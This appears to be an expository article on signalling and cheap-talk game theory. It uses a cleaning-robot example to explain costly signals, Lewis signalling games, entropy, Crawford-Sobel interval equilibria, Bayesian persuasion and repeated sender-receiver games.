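# Signalling by a sequential decision-maker: cheap talk, costly signals and the trade-off with task reward

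## The setting: an agent that earns reward and informs an observer

In signalling by a sequential decision-maker, an agent carries out a task step by step while conveying something it knows to an observer. Take a cleaning robot that must reach a door at the far end of a hall and then clean one of two rooms behind it, the office or the kitchen. The robot has the day's schedule, but a caretaker at a desk in the hall does not, and wants to unlock the correct room in time. The left-hand route to the door takes four steps and the right-hand route takes six. A robot built only to arrive early goes left every day, so the caretaker learns nothing by watching it. If the robot instead goes left before cleaning the office and right before cleaning the kitchen, the caretaker can tell which room to unlock, but the robot takes two extra steps on every kitchen day.

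With a loudspeaker, the robot could announce the room and still take the short route. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk, meaning messages that do not themselves lower the sender's payoff, are not binding and cannot be checked directly. The detour is a costly signal, an observable action that conveys information and lowers the sender's payoff from the task. Agents often have to rely on costly signals. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) mentions robots that work in nuclear stores, caves or the deep ocean, where radio may fail, and settings where an adversary can jam or tap a wireless link.

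### The task as a Markov decision process

The robot's walk to the door is a small Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, positions in the hall), a set of actions (the moves), a reward function R(s, a) that gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. If every step earns a reward of −1, the left-hand trajectory has a return, or total reward, of −4, and the right-hand one −6.

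The measure of task reward depends on whether the task ends. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) uses tasks that stop after finitely many steps, so it adds up the rewards. Wu and colleagues study tasks that run forever, where a sum would usually grow without limit, so they use the long-run average reward per step.

An agent that also has to inform someone needs a policy π(a | s, m), which takes the private fact m as an input along with the state s. If m has no bearing on the task, this extra input doesn't help the agent earn reward. In the setting of Wu and colleagues, some policy that always picks the same action in the same state earns the highest possible average reward. But an observer who knows that policy can predict every action from the state, and so learns nothing about m from the action. To convey m, the agent has to vary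 its behaviour with m, which lowers its reward unless several actions are equally good. If both routes had taken four steps, the robot could have signalled with its choice of route without losing reward.

### What the receiver infers

The robot is the sender, the player with private information, and the caretaker is the receiver, who observes something and draws a conclusion or acts on it. Economists call the private fact the sender's type when it concerns the sender itself, such as its ability or its goal. The receiver begins with a prior belief, say that office and kitchen are equally likely, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

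P(kitchen | route) = P(route | kitchen) × P(kitchen) / P(route)

Suppose the robot always goes left before the office, but tosses a coin to pick its route before the kitchen. The caretaker sees a right turn on a quarter of all days, and on those days the room is always the kitchen. After a left turn, the probability of the kitchen is (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4), or 1/3, so a caretaker who then unlocks the office will be correct two times in three. Overall, the caretaker opens the correct room three times in four.

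This calculation assumes that the receiver knows P(route | kitchen). Under a different policy, the same left turn would support a different conclusion, or none. So the receiver needs a reason to assume that the sender follows a particular policy, and the sender needs a reason to expect the receiver to assume it.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis studied this mutual dependence in its simplest form in *Convention* (1969). His example was the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which one lantern in the church tower meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. The sexton in the tower can see the army but can only hang lanterns, while Paul Revere, who can prepare the defence, sees only the lanterns. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) returns to this example.

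*Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the smallest version, in which a fair coin picks one of two states. The sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and picks one of two acts. Each state has one correct act. If the receiver picks it, both players get a payoff of, say, 1. Otherwise they get nothing.

Each player has four possible rules. Under two of the sender's rules, the signal depends on the state, and under the other two it is always the same. Likewise, the receiver's act depends on the signal under two rules and is always the same under the other two. Of the sixteen pairs of rules, two succeed every time, two fail every time, and the other twelve succeed half the time on average.

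A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Both pairs that always succeed are Nash equilibria, and Lewis called them signalling systems. They are also separating equilibria, because the sender sends a different signal in each state. There is also a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always performs the same act. They succeed only half the time, but neither can do better by changing alone. If the sender made its signals informative, the receiver would still perform the same act, and if the receiver began responding to signals, it would still get the same one in every state.

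Skyrms points out that exchanging the two signals in both players' rules leaves every payoff unchanged, so neither signalling system is better than the other. This symmetry makes the signals' meaning purely conventional, and two lanterns could equally have meant "by land". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that, in Lewis's analysis, a convention is a solution to a recurring coordination problem. It perpetuates itself because nobody has a reason to depart from it while others conform, and it is arbitrary because another solution would also have worked.

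Laboratory groups settle on different codes. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had groups of six senders and six receivers play the game for money over 60 rounds, re-pairing them at random each round. The states and signals were keyboard symbols with no obvious order or association. When the two states were equally likely, most participants were following a common signalling system by the 30th round, and groups differed in which symbol stood for which state. When one state came up 90% of the time, four of eight groups failed to reach a signalling system. A receiver then loses little by ignoring the signal, because always guessing the common state is right 90% of the time.

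### Babbling

When messages are free, an uninformative equilibrium always exists. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's choice of message does not depend on the state and the receiver chooses the best act given the prior belief. The equilibrium concept, slightly richer than Nash's, requires that the sender's message be optimal given the receiver's response, that the receiver's act be optimal given the receiver's belief, and that the belief follow from Bayes' rule after any message the sender might actually send. Babbling meets all three conditions, however much the two players could gain from communicating.

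Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, find this result absurd for people who share a language. In their example, a job applicant whose interests match the employer's could say "swordfish" to report high ability and "sauerkraut" to report low ability, provided the employer understood the code. Equilibrium theory treats that code, plain English and meaningless noise as equally possible. Farrell and Rabin argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead. The argument is persuasive for speech but less useful for a robot's route, which has no dictionary meaning and can at most suggest a reading, as when the kitchen happens to lie on the right.

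Babbling can also arise when the signal is an action that reduces task reward. Suppose the robot goes left every day and the caretaker unlocks the office whatever the robot does. A right turn would then take two extra steps without changing which room is unlocked, and the caretaker learns nothing from seeing the same route every day. Whether the robot keeps going left depends on how the caretaker would react to a right turn. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the caretaker would believe in that case, because the robot never turns right. If the caretaker would take a right turn to mean "kitchen", the robot would do better to turn right on kitchen days, as long as opening the correct room is worth more than two steps. Sokota and colleagues describe how two learning agents can end up babbling. The sender first learns to take whichever action earns the most reward, the receiver then has no reason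 to base its guess on that action, and the sender is left with no incentive to convey anything.

### Measuring information in bits

Lewis's game explains why agents would send or heed signals, but it has no general measure of how much a signal conveys. Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides one. Planer and Godfrey-Smith see the two theories as complementary, because each explains something the other assumes. Lewis explained why agents would become senders and receivers, and Shannon worked out what the channel between them must be like.

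The entropy of a random quantity X is its uncertainty,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of X and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. Two equally likely messages have an entropy of 1 bit. If one message has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because the receiver could already guess well without being told. A message known in advance has an entropy of zero.

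Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Before the robot moves, the caretaker's uncertainty about the room is 1 bit. Under the coin-tossing policy, a right turn removes all of it. A left turn, which occurs on three days in four, leaves odds of two to one, or 0.92 bits of entropy. The remaining uncertainty is 0.69 bits on average, so the route conveys 0.31 bits.

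| Robot's policy | Average return | Caretaker opens the correct room | Information about the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | −4 | 1/2 of days | 0 bits |
| Left for the office, coin toss for the kitchen | −4.5 | 3/4 of days | 0.31 bits |
| Left for the office, right for the kitchen | −5 | every day | 1 bit |

The last two columns measure different things. Skyrms notes that signals can carry the maximum information even when the receiver performs the wrong act every time. A caretaker who had learned the code backwards would receive 1 bit a day and never open the correct room. Mutual information measures how much an observer who knows the sender's policy could find out. By the data processing inequality, a guess based only on the observation carries no more information about the private fact than the observation does.

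### Two ways to combine reward and information

One way to state the sender's double task is to put a price on being understood. In the Markov coding games of Sokota and colleagues, where a sender conveys a random message through its trajectory in an MDP, both players maximise the expected value of

return + ζ × (1 if the receiver's guess is correct, 0 if not).

The weight ζ, which they call the message priority, is the amount of reward a correct guess is worth. For the robot, always going left yields −4 + ζ/2 and the full code yields −5 + ζ, so the full code's detour is worth making only when ζ is above 2. The coin-tossing policy yields −4.5 + 3ζ/4, which is the average of the other two, so it never beats both.

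Alternatively, the agent can convey as much as possible while earning at least a fixed minimum return. Wu and colleagues use this approach to maximise the rate of communication, in bits per step, subject to an average reward of at least V and a limit on the probability of error. If the robot's average return per trip must be at least −4.5, it can turn right on at most a quarter of days. The coin-tossing policy is then the most informative one available, although no weight ζ would have made it the only optimal policy.

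How much information the sender can convey under a reward floor also depends on what it has to report. The robot in the example has a new one-bit fact to report every day. If it instead had one long message to spread over many days, it could encode the message as a sequence of routes in which a quarter of the turns go right. A choice with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so over a long enough run the robot could communicate reliably at rates approaching 0.81 bits per trip, with the same average return of −4.5. The capacity under a reward floor is the highest rate of reliable communication that the floor permits.

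### Three questions that separate the models

Models of signalling differ first in whether the signal is a separate, costless message or the task action itself. A sender with costless messages can carry out the task exactly as it would have in silence, and the difficulty is whether the receiver should believe the messages. Farrell and Rabin stress that talk affects payoffs only indirectly, because people respond to it. When the signal is a task action, informing the receiver can reduce the sender's reward. That loss may make the signal more credible, if a sender of a different type would not find it worth accepting. Farrell and Rabin trace this idea to the economist Michael Spence's work of the 1970s, in which an informed party reveals its type through costly actions.

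Models also differ in what the receiver observes. In the model of Sokota and colleagues, the receiver sees the sender's whole trajectory, including its actions. Wu and colleagues object that an agent's actions are usually hidden from others, so their receiver sees only the sequence of states. The difference hardly matters when the cleaning robot is on a dry floor, since its position shows which way it steered. But on a wet floor the robot may steer right and slide left, and a caretaker who sees only its positions may draw the wrong conclusion. The sender then has to protect its message against noise that it cannot fully control.

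Wolitzky shows that even when messages are free, the outcome can depend heavily on whether the two players want the same thing. If sender and receiver have identical preferences, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the cases in between in 1982. Sokota and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both assume that the players cooperate. A designer can then give the sender and the receiver matching halves of a code before the task begins, and the receiver has no reason to doubt the sender. A robot watched by a burglar would have no use for such a code and would do better to take the same route every day.

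## Free messages between players with different interests

Suppose the cleaning robot must use cheap talk, announced over a loudspeaker, to tell the caretaker how long a room will take to clean. The job takes between zero and sixty minutes, with every length equally likely. The robot has inspected the room and knows how long the job will take, but the caretaker doesn't. The caretaker has to book the room for the robot and wants the booking to fit the job exactly. The robot's payoff is highest when the booking is three minutes longer than the job.

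This is a case of the model that Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built to study partly conflicting interests. In its best-known version, the state θ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The sender observes θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. Their losses are

receiver: (a − θ)²  sender: (a − θ − b)²

The bias b is the amount by which the sender's ideal action exceeds the receiver's, and both players know its value. The robot's bias is 1/20 of an hour. Both players want longer bookings for longer jobs, so both can gain from communicating.

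### Why exact reports fail

A robot with a 20-minute job would say 23 if the caretaker believed every report, and 26 if the caretaker subtracted three minutes from each. Farrell and Rabin make the general point that if the receiver subtracts c from every claim, the sender adds b + c. So when b is above zero, no equilibrium of the one-shot game lets the receiver learn θ exactly, though *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that repeated play can change this.

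Truthful reporting fails only when the sender can exaggerate by a small amount. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the receiver believed every report, a sender in state 0 would claim 1/4, because the resulting action would miss the sender's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, however, even the smallest exaggeration would move the action further from the sender's ideal than the truth would. If cleaning jobs came only in whole quarter-hours, the robot would do best by telling the truth, since the smallest exaggeration would leave it with twelve minutes too many instead of three too few.

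Vague messages can have the same effect when the state is continuous. According to Farrell and Rabin, the mistake in the pessimistic argument is to assume that a meaningful message must have a precise meaning. If the caretaker responds to announcements with only a few bookings, the available exaggerations may all be too large to tempt the robot.

### The interval equilibria

Suppose the sender reports only which of N intervals contains θ, and let the cut-offs between them be 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. With a squared loss, the receiver's best action is the mean of θ given the message, which is the midpoint of the interval:

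aᵢ = (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ) / 2

A sender exactly at the cut-off tᵢ must be indifferent between the actions on either side. If it strictly preferred the higher one, senders just below the cut-off would prefer it too and would send the wrong message. Indifference means that the sender's ideal action lies halfway between the two:

tᵢ + b = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁) / 2

Substituting the midpoints and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

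Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. Low reports can be precise because they run against the sender's bias, while high reports have to be vague. If the first interval has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Two messages are possible when b is below 1/4, three when it is below 1/12 and four when it is below 1/24. For the robot, these limits are 15 minutes, 5 minutes and 2½ minutes. In babbling, the caretaker books half an hour whatever the robot announces. This is possible at every bias, because with N = 1 the condition becomes 0 < 1.

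This limit applies to every equilibrium. Wolitzky proves that every equilibrium takes the interval form, using a lower bound on the distance between two actions. If two bookings, a and a larger a′, both occur in equilibrium, then at some job length θ* the robot is indifferent between them, so its ideal booking, θ* + b, lies halfway between. Only robots with jobs no longer than θ* ask for a, so the caretaker sets a no higher than θ*. The halfway point is therefore at least b above a, which means the two bookings are at least 2b apart and only a limited number can fit in an hour. Crawford and Sobel proved for a wider class of preferences that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in that proof, and the theorem still holds.

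### Three minutes of bias

With b = 1/20, the condition allows three intervals, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 is 0.6, but not four, which would give 1.2. The intervals are 8, 20 and 32 minutes long, with cut-offs at θ = 0.133 and θ = 0.467. A robot with an 8-minute job would like 11 minutes, halfway between the 4-minute and 18-minute bookings it can obtain.

| Messages | Cut-offs | Caretaker books | Receiver's expected loss | Information |
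|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 30 min | 0.083 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 24 min | 12 or 42 min | 0.023 | 0.97 bits |
| 3 | 8 and 28 min | 4, 18 or 44 min | 0.016 | 1.40 bits |

The information in the last column is the entropy of the message, because θ fully determines which message the robot sends. The expected loss is the average squared error in hours. As Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, calculate, it equals

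1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3

when there are N messages. The first term, 0.0093 for three messages, is the loss from dividing the hour into three equal parts. The second, 0.0067, comes from the unequal lengths that the bias imposes. Taking square roots, the caretaker's typical error is 7.6 minutes, compared with 17.3 under babbling.

Vague messages hurt the caretaker more than the robot's bias would. If the caretaker let the robot make its own bookings, every booking would be three minutes too long, and the loss would be b², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Jain and Roy also consider a receiver who commits to an action rule in advance, and note that capping the expert's discretion works well when the conflict of interest is small.

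In one model, a receiver who cannot commit in this way can still influence the bias through public news. For example, a regional manager advises headquarters on factory capacity and wants a larger expansion than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. A public study of demand therefore changes how much the manager can credibly say about local conditions. Bayes' rule fixes the average expected conflict, so the study can only change how that conflict is divided among its possible reports. If the study fully revealed demand, the manager could make five distinctions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. The best study reveals demand only partly, so that the manager can make four distinctions after one report and two after the other.

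### Which equilibrium to expect

The robot's expected loss is always the caretaker's plus b², so before the inspection both prefer three messages to two and two to babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both players are better off in advance with the equilibrium that has the most intervals. After the inspection, the robot may prefer a less informative equilibrium. If the job takes 27 minutes, the robot's ideal booking is 30 minutes, which it would get under babbling, but the three-message equilibrium gives it 18. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) regard the fact that both players agree in advance as a weak reason to expect the equilibrium with the most intervals, because some sender type always prefers a different one once it has its private information.

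They also find the usual name, "most informative equilibrium", misleading, because adding a message seldom just subdivides the existing intervals. In the two-message equilibrium, the caretaker learns that a 26-minute job takes more than 24 minutes. In the three-message equilibrium, the caretaker learns only that the same job takes between 8 and 28 minutes, so they no longer know that it takes more than 24.

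Chen and colleagues propose a test that an equilibrium passes if the sender with the lowest type does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew its type. Suppose a robot's room needs no cleaning, and its ideal booking is three minutes. If the caretaker knew this, the robot would get zero minutes, three away from its ideal. The three-message equilibrium passes because it gives the robot four minutes, only one away. The two-message equilibrium gives it twelve minutes and babbling gives it thirty, so both fail. To support the test, Chen and colleagues add either a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and the receiver always believes it, or a small cost of lying. As these additions shrink to zero, every remaining equilibrium in which higher types send higher messages and get higher actions passes the test.

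Joseph Farrell's stricter test lets the sender invent a new message, which the receiver must believe if the sender types it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. Chen and colleagues note that when the uniform-quadratic game has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes this test.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for honesty in large language models, uses the maximum number of intervals to detect over-revelation. A model that makes fewer distinctions than the maximum may be playing a coarser equilibrium, but one that makes many more reveals more than any equilibrium of this kind permits.

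### When a claim is credible

Farrell and Rabin discuss when a listener should believe a claim. In their job-applicant example, a firm called Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, and the two ability levels are equally likely. With high ability, Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. With low ability, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. Either claim about her ability is therefore self-signalling, meaning that Sally wants Rayco to believe it if and only if it is true, so Rayco can safely believe her.

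Now suppose the demanding job gives Sally a payoff of 2 whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally would also claim high ability, so the claim conveys nothing. Rayco gains 3 from correctly filling the undemanding job and 1 from correctly filling the demanding one, so it offers her the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally then gets 0, although she would have told the truth and Rayco would have gained by believing her. The booking game lies between these cases, because a robot with a longer job prefers a longer booking but also has an incentive to exaggerate a little.

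A sender may also prefer to say nothing. In another example, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task and she gets 2. If Rayco stays uninformed, it hires her as a manager who is free to choose the task, and she gets 3. She still reveals the task in one equilibrium, but only because Rayco interprets everything she could say, including "I won't tell you", as naming one task or the other. Farrell and Rabin reject this equilibrium for the same reason they reject the babbling equilibrium. They therefore also reject the rule that talk will convey as much as incentives allow.

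A statement about the speaker's own future actions must also be what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. Suppose Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis's announcement that she will hunt stag is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis does best to join her. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis intends to hunt rabbits, she would rather have Calliope hunt stag, which raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope should disregard the announcement. Farrell and Rabin see merit in this argument but suspect that talking would still help the two hunters. They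 add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

### A sender that can commit to a rule

In the booking game, the robot is hard to believe because it chooses its announcement after inspecting the room. If it had to publish a rule for its announcements before the inspection and could not depart from it, the game would become what economists call Bayesian persuasion, after work by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011. The receiver still draws conclusions by Bayes' rule and does what is best for itself, but the sender no longer needs an incentive to follow the rule in each state.

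With quadratic losses, the robot would commit to telling the whole truth. Its expected loss is the caretaker's average squared error plus b² under any rule, so it does best by reducing that error to zero. The robot's loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025, and the caretaker's from 0.016 to zero. *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2015) finds a similar contrast when the state and a private bias of the sender have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The optimal message is a linear function of the state and the bias if the sender can commit, but a sender that cannot commit has to group states together, even though the channel is noiseless and has unlimited capacity.

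Commitment can also help a sender mislead. Wolitzky illustrates this with an example from Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid. The state is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses action 0, 1 or 2. The sender's payoff is the number of the action, whatever the state. The receiver gets 0 from action 0, 1/3 from an action that matches the state, and −1 from action 1 or 2 if it doesn't match. It therefore takes action 1 or 2 only if it is at least 75% sure of the corresponding state. Without communication, it chooses 0.

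Suppose the sender always says "2" in state 2, and also says "2" a third of the time in state 1. After hearing "2", the receiver assigns state 2 a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4

which is just enough to make it willing to take action 2. After hearing "1", it knows that the state is 1 and takes action 1. If the sender has committed to this rule, the receiver hears "2" two times in three and the sender's expected payoff is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1, or 5/3. An honest rule would have given it only 3/2.

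This arrangement fails without commitment. In state 1 the sender would rather say "2" every time, since that yields 2 instead of 1, and "2" would then carry no information. In equilibrium, a sender that cares only about the action must get the same payoff from every message it uses. In one equilibrium of the example, the sender follows the same rule but the receiver, being indifferent after hearing "2", takes actions 2 and 0 equally often. Each message then yields 1, which is the most the sender can get from cheap talk. Commitment therefore raises the sender's expected payoff by 2/3 and leaves the receiver's unchanged at 1/9.

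A graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief p that the state is 2 shows both values. The payoff is 1 for p up to 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upwards. Bayes' rule requires only that the beliefs produced by the messages average out to the prior, here 1/2. A committed sender can produce any such mix of beliefs, so its best payoff lies on the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. At p = 1/2, that curve follows the line from a payoff of 1 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 3/4, and has height 5/3. Without commitment, the sender cannot average a high payoff with a low one, so its best payoff is the highest level it can secure at beliefs on both sides of the prior, which is 1.

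Cheap talk can also inform the receiver when the sender wants the same thing in every state, provided the sender has more than one thing to report. In another of Wolitzky's examples, due to Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller wants a buyer to take either of two goods. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller can credibly say which good is better because it doesn't mind which one the buyer takes, though a claim that both are excellent would not inform the buyer. This raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts how robust such equilibria are. In the example with two states, the sender has to randomise differently in each state although it is indifferent between its messages, so a slight private preference over the receiver's actions could determine which message it sends.

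### Revealing, hiding and randomising

Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, characterise what a committed sender does when the set of states is finite. The sender may give every state its own message. It may hide information by assigning several states to one message, which leaves the receiver uncertain, though each state always produces the same message. Or it may randomise, so that one state sometimes produces a message that another state also uses. The paper calls this last policy misinformation, and the rule that earned 5/3 above is an example.

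The paper proves that a committed sender reveals nothing in zero-sum games. It also proves that when the receiver tries to identify the state and the sender's expected payoff varies continuously with the receiver's belief, the sender's best policy is to reveal either everything or nothing. Other policies can therefore be best only if the payoff jumps, as when a small change in belief makes the receiver switch actions. The paper gives exact conditions under which randomising beats every deterministic rule, including cases where the best deterministic rule is fully honest. Its procedure for finding the best policy compares finitely many combinations of beliefs. In the example above, the only beliefs to consider are 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, and the best pair with a weighted average of 1/2 is 0 and 3/4.

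*Information Revelation Through Signalling* (Deori and Kulkarni, 2022) studies a receiver who tries to identify as many states as possible and a sender who commits to a deterministic rule, judging each rule by the receiver response that is worst for the sender. It defines informativeness as the smallest number of states that the receiver identifies correctly in any equilibrium, which is how much the receiver can count on learning. To calculate this number, the paper uses a graph whose points are the states and whose links depend only on the sender's utility. In equilibrium, the sender divides the graph into cliques, groups in which every two points are linked, and uses one signal for each clique. The receiver can identify one state per clique, so informativeness is the smallest number of cliques that cover the graph. If it equals the number of states, all equilibria are separating, and if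 it equals one, all are pooling.

This count ignores probabilities, so it can differ sharply from a measurement in bits. With eight equally likely states and two signals, the receiver identifies two states whether the sender groups them four and four or seven and one. The first grouping conveys 1 bit and the second only 0.54. But the count gives a guarantee across all equilibria, whereas the 1.4 bits in the booking game hold only if the players reach the finest equilibrium.

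### The difficulty of finding a good equilibrium

The booking game has a formula for its best equilibrium because its states and actions lie on a line and the bias is constant. For an arbitrary finite table of payoffs, finding an equilibrium is trivial because babbling is always one, but finding a good one can be very hard. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that approximating the sender's best equilibrium payoff within a certain constant is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for doing so would yield efficient methods for every problem in the class NP. The same holds for the highest total payoff in any equilibrium. Deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does is also NP-hard.

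If the sender can commit in advance to how it will signal, its problem becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Babichenko and colleagues attribute the difficulty of cheap talk to two features. In every state, the sender must use only messages that are optimal in that state. It can also deviate only to messages already in use, because the receiver has no established interpretation of any others. Linear programming could handle either feature alone, but the two together make the problem hard.

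Computing the sender's best equilibrium remains easy in some cases. It takes polynomial time for any fixed number of states, and linear time when the receiver has only two actions. It is also easy when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, as in Lipnowski and Ravid's example. The sender never needs more messages than there are states to reach its best equilibrium. Babichenko and colleagues left open whether an efficient method exists for a large number of states when the receiver has three actions, or any other fixed number above two.

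## Free messages repeated while the state changes

In the booking game, the robot announces the length of one job and the caretaker makes one booking. If the robot reports on a new job every day, the caretaker can check whether the reports are plausible as a set. The caretaker knows how often long jobs come up, so a robot that calls every job long soon loses credibility.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, worked out how much such checks can achieve. The state follows a Markov chain, as in an MDP where actions don't affect the state. Each day the sender sees the state and sends a message, the receiver chooses an action, and the sender sees that action. Payoffs depend only on the state and the action. The players don't observe their payoffs during the game, so the receiver can't use them to catch a lie. A payoff tomorrow counts δ times as much as one today,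 and δ is close to 1, meaning the players are very patient.

Their leading example translates easily into bookings. Each day's job is light or heavy with equal probability, whatever the job was the day before, and the caretaker makes a short or a long booking. With a value of 1.5 for the one payoff that the example leaves open, the two players get:

| | Short booking | Long booking |
|---|---|---|
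| Light job | robot 1.5, caretaker 2 | robot 2, caretaker 1 |
| Heavy job | robot 1, caretaker −1 | robot 2, caretaker 1 |

The robot always wants a long booking, though it minds a short one less when the job is light. The caretaker wants a short booking only for a light job, and must be at least two-thirds sure the job is light before making one. In a single round, the robot can't credibly assure the caretaker of this. If one announcement led the caretaker to book short, some other announcement would have to make the caretaker think a heavy job more likely, and the robot would make that other announcement every time. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore babbling, in which the caretaker always books long, the robot gets 2 and the caretaker gets 1.

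### A quota on each report

Now suppose the caretaker divides time into blocks of 2N days and allows the robot N reports of "light" and N of "heavy" in each block. The caretaker books as the reports suggest until the robot exceeds either quota. For the rest of the block, the caretaker ignores the robot and makes whichever booking has been less frequent so far, so every block contains N short and N long bookings. If the robot reports truthfully and the caretaker listens nearly all the time, the robot's average payoff is close to (1.5 + 2)/2, or 1.75, and the caretaker's is close to (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5.

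The robot would still prefer a long booking every day, but it can't get that. If it says "heavy" every day, it uses up its quota of "heavy" reports halfway through the block and gets short bookings for the other half. It can choose only which jobs get the short bookings. Over one light and one heavy day, truthful reports earn it 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. If it swaps the two reports, the light job gets a long booking and the heavy job a short one, which earns only 2 + 1 = 3. Reports unrelated to the jobs would earn an average of 3.25 over two days, also less than truthful reports.

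Discounting complicates the argument because an impatient robot prefers to have its long bookings first. In the smallest version of the scheme, the caretaker follows the robot's report on the first of every two days and makes the opposite booking on the second, regardless of the job. A robot that calls a light job heavy gains 0.5 today but loses an average of 0.75 tomorrow, when it gets a short booking instead of a long one. Telling the truth is therefore better for the robot if it is patient enough, with δ above 2/3.

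This version wastes every second day, but longer blocks waste only a small share of their days. If the robot always told the truth, the caretaker would on average stop listening about 7 days before the end of a 100-day block and about 79 days before the end of a 10,000-day block. The robot's best strategy may include some lies, particularly near the end of a block. But Renault and colleagues point out that this strategy must earn at least about as much as honesty would. Because the number of short bookings is fixed, the robot can earn that much only if the bookings fit the jobs on most days. In this example, a mismatch on 4% of days lowers its average payoff by 0.01.

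The caretaker also needs a reason to follow the scheme, because once the robot has used up its "heavy" quota, the caretaker has to book short without knowing the job. That yields 0.5 on average, while a long booking would yield 1. The robot therefore threatens to babble forever if the caretaker departs from the scheme. Babbling would reduce the caretaker's payoff from about 1.5 to 1 and raise the robot's from 1.75 to 2. Repetition thus adds an equilibrium in which the sender does worse than in a single round. The receiver can never do worse than it would under babbling, since it can always ignore the messages.

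The caretaker's 1.5 is also the most anyone in the caretaker's position could get, even with full knowledge of every job. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* gives a reason to doubt such outcomes. In its model of repeated advice on independent problems, no outcome close to the receiver's best survives if the players can renegotiate. The efficient outcomes that survive are compromises between the two players.

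### Lies that a count cannot expose

The general theorem of Renault and colleagues describes which payoffs patient players can reach. Let y(s) be the receiver's response to a report of state s. A sender that keeps to its quotas reports each state as often as it occurs, but can still lie about the state on a given day. In equilibrium, the players can get arbitrarily close to the payoffs from truthful reporting if the sender does at least as well by telling the truth as by any lie that preserves these frequencies, and the receiver gets at least its babbling payoff. The proof also assumes that some response rule y satisfies both conditions strictly, and that the players see a shared random number each day.

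The first condition reduces to a simple test. For every permutation φ, meaning every way of exchanging the names of the states,

Σ u(s, y(s)) ≥ Σ u(s, y(φ(s)))

where u is the sender's payoff and the sums run over all states. With light and heavy jobs, the only exchange to check is the swap, and the test is 3.5 ≥ 3. The probabilities of the states don't appear in it. Even if nine jobs in ten were light, a robot that called some light jobs heavy would have to call equally many heavy jobs light to keep its totals right.

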